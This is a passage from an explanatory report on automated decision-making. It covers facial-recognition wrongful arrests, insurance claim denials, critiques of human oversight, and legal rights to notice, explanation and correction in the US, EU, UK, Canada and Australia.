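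Dillon spent one night in jail, but others were held much longer. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, and she was jailed for about six months (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Her lawsuit alleges that North Dakota police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a Jacksonville car theft that investigators later determined he had not committed (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*). The ACLU says a man wrongly arrested by the same sheriff's office lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

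The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined police records from across the country and found that 15 of the 23 departments with detailed records had arrested people identified by facial recognition software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, according to Biometric Update. The records of 17 other departments were not detailed enough to tell. In the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, police had failed to collect key evidence in five, relied on problematic witness statements in six and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, according to Slashdot's summary. Most of these failures would have been bad police work even without the software, but the match gave officers a reason to stop investigating.

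Seven of those eight people were Black. According to an earlier ACLU study cited in Fortune (2025), Black Americans are more likely to be arrested for minor offences, so their faces are more likely to be in the mugshot databases that police search. The software also tends to make more false matches for people of colour. A reviewer who checks every match equally badly will therefore pass on more errors about Black people.

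Written rules did not prevent these arrests. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. Prosecutors dropped a cheque fraud charge against him after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not decided whether the detective relied on the match alone.

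British police have an extra reviewer, an operator who verifies a facial recognition match before passing it to investigators. The investigators are then supposed to look for other evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this and thought a match was evidence rather than intelligence. Some had not made enough enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the match. The operator's approval may have added to the problem, because investigators could think someone had confirmed the suspect's identity when the operator had only compared two faces.

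### Insurance denials in about a second

In some insurance reviews, doctors spend too little time on each claim to find errors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software checked whether Cigna accepted the billed test or procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim went to a company doctor to be denied. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

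At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. No one can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not look at the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, low-cost procedures, and that it never led to a denial of care because patients had already had the treatment. PxDx does use fixed rules rather than a language model. A fixed rule may be reasonable for cheap tests if the list is right and patients can easily correct a mistake. But in its reply, Cigna did not explain what the doctors' approval added. If a patient had an unusual reason for a test that was recorded only in the notes, the result would be the same as if no doctor had been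 involved, and the patient might have to pay the bill.

### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Florence's policy and Cigna's doctors both made a process look safer than it was. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, argues that this is a general danger. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software.

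Experiments suggest that people usually can't do what the policies expect of them, which is to notice when the software is wrong and overrule it. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed system because an official is supposed to check it, and when the system harms someone, the official gets the blame instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

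In the US inventory of federal AI uses, a tool can be exempt from the stricter reporting rules if an official signs the decision, and nobody has to show that the official catches errors.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

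The evidence on human reviewers may be less bleak than Green suggests. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and doctors did better with warnings. These findings are a reason to design review carefully, but they don't refute Green, because few agencies have tested whether their own reviewers do as well. Agencies could produce the evidence he asks for at little expense by planting known errors in the cases their reviewers check.

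Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the criticism but thinks better design can address it. In a 2023 paper he proposes treating reviewers with "institutionalised distrust", much as democracies treat people in power. Reviewers would serve for limited periods, decide in groups and answer to someone who checks their work. This would cost more, and members of a group can make the same mistake, but oversight would not depend on one official's vigilance.

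A more practical objection is that removing the duty to review may leave no check at all, as with Michigan's automatic fraud findings. If an agency will use a system anyway, a reviewer who catches even 20% of the errors helps some people, as long as the agency does not treat that review as proof that the system is safe. Green's criticism is strongest where the promise of review persuades a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

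### Reviewing every case, adverse actions or a sample

An agency with limited staff has to choose which decisions to review. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 5,000 stop a payment and 95,000 continue one. It gets 3,000 decisions wrong, including 1,000 of the stops, and has 4,000 hours of staff time for review. Assume officials catch 20% of errors if they have 2.4 minutes per file and 70% if they have 48 minutes.

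| What officials review | Files | Minutes per file | Wrong stops caught | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | 2.4 | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 2,000 |
| Stops only | 5,000 | 48 | 700 of 1,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| A random sample | 5,000 | 48 | 35 of 1,000 | 70 of 2,000 |

The catch rates are guesses, but the review times are just staff hours divided by the number of cases reviewed. Reviewing every decision leaves staff so little time for each one that they miss most errors of both kinds. Full review makes more sense for a body with few cases, such as a parole board, which could spend 48 minutes on each of 200 cases in 160 hours.

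Reviewing only decisions to stop payments protects the people with the most to lose, and it works best before the payment stops. It does not find people receiving money they are not entitled to. Some of those payments are fraud, and others will become debts that honest claimants have to repay years later. The agency could also be tempted to define "stop" narrowly, so that suspensions and reduced payments would not be reviewed.

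A random sample catches few errors but is the only one of the three that can measure the error rate well. If officials find 105 errors in 5,000 sampled files, and seeded tests show that they catch 70% of errors, the true rate is about 105/(0.7 × 5,000) = 3%. A sudden rise in this rate would reveal a new fault, such as HMRC's unnoticed change from a one-year to a five-year search. The agency can review the sample after the decisions take effect, but then the review does not prevent harm in those cases.

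The agency can combine the last two methods. If it spends 400 of the 4,000 hours on a random sample of 500 continued payments, it should find about seven errors, enough for it to notice if the number doubles and stays that high. Officials would still have 43 minutes for each proposed stop, including Lund's, long enough to see that her earnings come from two employers and to phone the shop.

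## Rights to notice, explanation and correction

An official can phone the shop, but Teresa Lund already knows that she stopped working there in January, and her bank statements prove it. If the agency has to tell her what it plans to do and wait for her answer, it can check its records against a source outside its databases. On the same principle, the US Privacy Act of 1974 directs federal agencies to collect information from the person concerned, as far as practicable, when that information could count against that person.

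This check works only if every step succeeds. Suppose 90% of letters arrive, 70% of the people who get one can tell which fact to disprove, 70% of those find proof in time, and staff handle 90% of the replies properly. Only about 40% of wrongly flagged people would clear themselves (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9).

The result for the other 60% depends on what the agency does when nobody answers. Robodebt treated silence as agreement with the averaged figure, and Denton County removed flagged voters who missed the deadline. Silence is weaker evidence than a reply with proof, because it may only mean that the letter went to an old address. The most protective laws therefore require an agency to check the facts itself as well as wait for a reply.

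### Computer matching under the US Privacy Act

Congress added such a rule to the Privacy Act in 1988, and it is now in the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*. It applies when agencies compare computer records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover benefit payments. State agencies that receive federal records for such a match must also follow it.

An agency may not suspend, stop or reduce a payment, or issue a final denial, because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person its findings and given them time to contest those findings. The person has 30 days to respond unless another law sets a different period.

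For income, verification means confirming the amount, whether the person had access to the money, and when. A rule like this would have blocked Robodebt's averaging. It would also help Lund, since staff would have to confirm that she received the shop's 900 in the months concerned.

The rule has wide exceptions. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it did not cover the immigrants on parole whom the Social Security Administration recorded as dead. It generally does not apply to an agency that compares only its own databases, to matches for tax administration, or to fraud matches by the Department of Health and Human Services. An internal committee can waive verification if it is highly confident in the data and the match shows only a person's identity and the amount of another benefit. An agency can also act during the notice period if waiting might threaten public health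 or safety.

Voter registration is not a cash or in-kind benefit, so the definition does not clearly cover SAVE's voter searches. A judge blocked those searches in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, but the Supreme Court later allowed them to resume.

An agency that supplies data for a match must stop supplying it if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification or notice, which protects people who never find out about the match. But a person harmed by a wrong record can get damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled in FAA v. Cooper that these damages do not cover mental distress.

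### Hearings and credit reports in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat many benefits as property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stopped their payments. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court let Social Security stop disability benefits before a hearing.

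The Court in Mathews weighed the person's potential loss, the risk of error under the existing process and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the safeguard's cost to the government. This test resembles comparing H, the harm of stopping a rightful payment, with B, the benefit of stopping a wrongful one at once. The test gives people more protection when a match is less reliable, but only if somebody has measured how often the match is wrong.

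Courts have also applied due process to formulas. Idaho used one to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), a federal judge found the formula so unreliable that its use violated due process.

These constitutional rights apply only against the government. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers private lenders, insurers, landlords and employers that use reports from credit bureaus or background-check companies. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. A lender only has to send a notice afterwards that names the bureau and explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

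That investigation is often weak because the bureau asks the company that supplied the entry to check it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reported in 2012 that the national bureaus referred about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied them. If the company looks only at its own faulty record, it will confirm the error.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) shows another limit. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals after comparing only first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case claim damages for the false matches, because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 were also flagged in their files but could not get damages for it because no business had seen the flag.

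### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include the right to have a human step in, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

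Article 22 sets no notice period. If a law authorises a benefits agency to stop payments automatically, Lund may be able to object only after the money stops. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but Article 22 has no equivalent of the American duty to verify a particular fact before acting on it.

A central question is who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

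The court disagreed. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

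A second case concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU noted in its judgment that the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated very good credit. That information therefore could not explain the refusal.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much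 the person may see.

This kind of explanation could expose the error in Lund's wages. If the agency wrote that her benefit would have continued with reported earnings of 1,450 instead of 2,350, she would notice the extra 900 and recognise it as her old wage from the shop.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed amendment would abandon the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise text that kept that structure but made the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision. The member states agreed on their position in October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital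 Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing article remains in force for now.

### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because an official makes them. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires an agency to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

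Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This would add a check in cases like Robert Dillon's, but both people can mistake a lookalike for the person in a grainy image. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule.

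When a decision that relies on an AI system's output harms someone, Article 86 gives them the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even if a human took the final decision. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it can help Lund get her money back but does not prevent her payments from being interrupted.

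Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 may therefore already apply, but it depends on the high-risk classification in Chapter III.

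The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to programs like Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS.

### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology, including rule-based systems, that "assists or replaces" the judgement of federal officials. A department must rate a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV. It must also give notice that it uses the system, check that the data are accurate and up to date, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

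The directive is broad, but it is a government policy, not a statute, so anyone harmed generally has to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law. It also does not bind the provinces. Applicants learn from its notice that a department uses a system, but the notice does not give them the findings about their own case before a refusal.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Companies and public bodies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The main restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The rules apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and they do not require the organisation to wait for the person's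 response before acting. HMRC staff made each of the child benefit suspensions themselves, so whether these rules would apply depends on whether staff who had little more than a travel match to go on were meaningfully involved.

Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the responsible official's. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. The requirement includes programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so it can cover summaries and flags. But a privacy policy describes a system in general terms, so Lund would learn nothing from it about the ferry or the shop.

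A court can also treat a computer's output as no decision at all. In the Australian case Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that seemed to excuse him from most of the interest on his tax debt. The Federal Court held by a majority that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so he could not hold the tax office to it.

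### When a tool only summarises or flags

The table shows how the public-sector rules apply when an official stops Lund's benefit after reading an AI summary of her file. Other laws on benefits and administrative procedure may give her more rights.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What must she get before the payment stops? |
|---|---|---|
| US matching rules | Yes, if a covered match produced the evidence | The findings and usually 30 days to contest them |
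| US due process | Yes | Usually notice and a chance to reply; a full hearing for some benefits |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the summary itself counts as the decision | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once in force, if the tool is high-risk | Notice that the agency uses the tool |
| Canada's directive | Yes, if the tool assists the official's judgement | Notice that the department uses the tool |
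| UK data protection law | Only if the official is not meaningfully involved | Nothing specific |
| Australian Privacy Act | Yes, if the summary is closely enough related to the decision | A general statement in a privacy policy |

The American rules hold up best because they depend on whether there was a data match or a loss of benefits, regardless of who or what makes the decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid them by having a person sign off on an automated decision.

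The SCHUFA judgment could close part of the gap in Europe. If officials stop benefits in almost every case where the summary reports a long absence, they draw strongly on the summary. Treating it as only preparation would then create the same loophole the court rejected. But the judgment was about a score that predicts behaviour, and an agency could reply that a summary only restates documents. It would also be harder to argue that the judgment applies if officials regularly disagreed with the summaries.

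Article 6 of the AI Act can exempt a system in a high-risk area from the high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment, and does not pose a significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means evaluating such things as their economic situation, behaviour or movements. A vendor could exploit the exemption by presenting a summary tool as mere preparation.

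Canadian courts have dealt with this problem in cases about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays immigration files and helps officers prepare reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes five of these cases. The immigration department says Chinook does not use AI for decision-making or recommend decisions. In two cases, the court rejected general objections to the tool because the applicants had not shown that it caused an error in their own case.

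Applicants won the other three because the officers' reasons did not fit the evidence. One refusal consisted largely of standard wording that appeared to come from Chinook, and the court found its reasoning illogical. In another, the officer doubted a study plan without addressing the applicant's detailed explanation of it. The court did not need to decide whether Chinook had caused the mistakes.

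This approach works when the error is visible in the reasons, as the wrong job duties were in Kémy Adé's refusal letter. It helps much less when the letter says only that the applicant does not meet a condition. The applicant then needs to see what the software showed the officer, but the department may have deleted it. In one of the five cases, a judge warned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. Neill-Fraser had a similar problem with the non-existent cases behind her parole condition. A duty to keep the summary with the file and disclose it would help even when the law treats the decision as made by a human.

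### How many people appeal and how many win

Few people appeal, although those who do often win. Medicare Advantage is the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 306,000 decisions, just under 10% of all denials.

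Neither percentage shows how many denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 81.7% probably overstates the error rate. Using the 10% as the error rate would treat every unappealed denial as correct. If a quarter of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 700,000 errors would have gone uncorrected. Some reversals follow new medical evidence, and the figures cover decisions made with and without software.

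The two sides in Mathews v. Eldridge disagreed about how to measure the reversal rate for disability benefit decisions. The rate was 58.6% counting only decisions that people had appealed to a hearing, and 3.3% counting all decisions. An agency may report a low rate of successful appeals because its decisions are hard to appeal. EPIC says people struggle even to get a human to hear an appeal over public benefits.

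Some people abandon disputes even though they still think they are right. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission followed up with 121 participants in its credit report study whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Of these, 84 still believed their reports contained errors, and half of the 84 planned to abandon the dispute. Some may have been mistaken, but a bureau would record all of their complaints as closed.

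Legal time limits can be short. The US Privacy Act gives an agency ten working days to acknowledge a request to correct a record, and normally 30 working days to review a refusal. The GDPR generally allows one month for a reply, with two more for complex requests. Court cases take far longer. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018, and the EU court ruled in December 2023. The Austrian phone customer won her right to an explanation in October 2019, but the EU court did not settle what the explanation should contain until February 2025. Test cases are slower than most, but a person who needs a housing benefit could not wait five years for it.

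### Whether corrections reach the copies

A person can get an error corrected and then be harmed by it again because another office kept a copy. When a US agency corrects a record, the Privacy Act requires it to notify others that received the record, if it logged the disclosure, but it does not have to log disclosures to its own staff. Under this rule, Lund's agency would have to send its correction to another department but not to its own debt office, which may still be using the five months abroad to calculate what she owes.

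The GDPR goes further. Under Article 19, an organisation must tell each recipient about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under Article 18, someone who contests the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, which could stop a false record from spreading during the dispute. In American credit reporting, people have to know to ask for corrections to be passed on. After a bureau deletes an entry, the person can ask it to notify businesses that received the report in the past six months, or employers that received it in the past two years.

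These duties cover sending the correction, and there are few good measurements of how often recipients apply it. Even a high rate can leave many people with an error in at least one system. If five systems hold a copy and each independently has a 90% chance of updating it, all five will be right in only 59% of cases. A provenance record listing every copy would let the agency check them before telling Lund that the matter is closed.

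### What strict duties cost

An agency that must verify and wait before stopping payments will pay some people for longer than it should. In HMRC's first rollout, an extra month of benefit for each of the 9,300 ineligible families would have cost around £1.1 million, assuming one child per family at about £1,400 a year, and somewhat more if some had several children. That is about 2% of the estimated £60 million saving, and the eligible families could have kept their payments while they answered.

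Verification also takes staff time. If checking each of the 23,794 cases against tax records took 20 minutes, it would take about 7,900 hours in total, or roughly five people working for a year. Their pay would be small next to £60 million, but HMRC did not have the experienced staff available when it needed them. An agency short of staff can investigate fewer people or skip the check. If the law requires the check, some fraud will go undetected, and eligible people in other queues may wait longer because staff have been moved to do the checks.

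Waiting is hardest to justify for new claims made with a stolen identity, because a letter sent to the address on the claim would only warn the criminal. The American matching rules bar a final denial before verification, so they may allow a brief hold on a first payment while staff check who is claiming. A long hold could itself count as an adverse action.

Explanations can also help fraudsters, because a letter listing the exact signs a scoring model uses would show people how to avoid them. This is a reason to let a regulator or court examine the model in private, as the EU court allows for trade secrets. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the facts about the claimant's own case, since Lund would already know if she had spent five months abroad.
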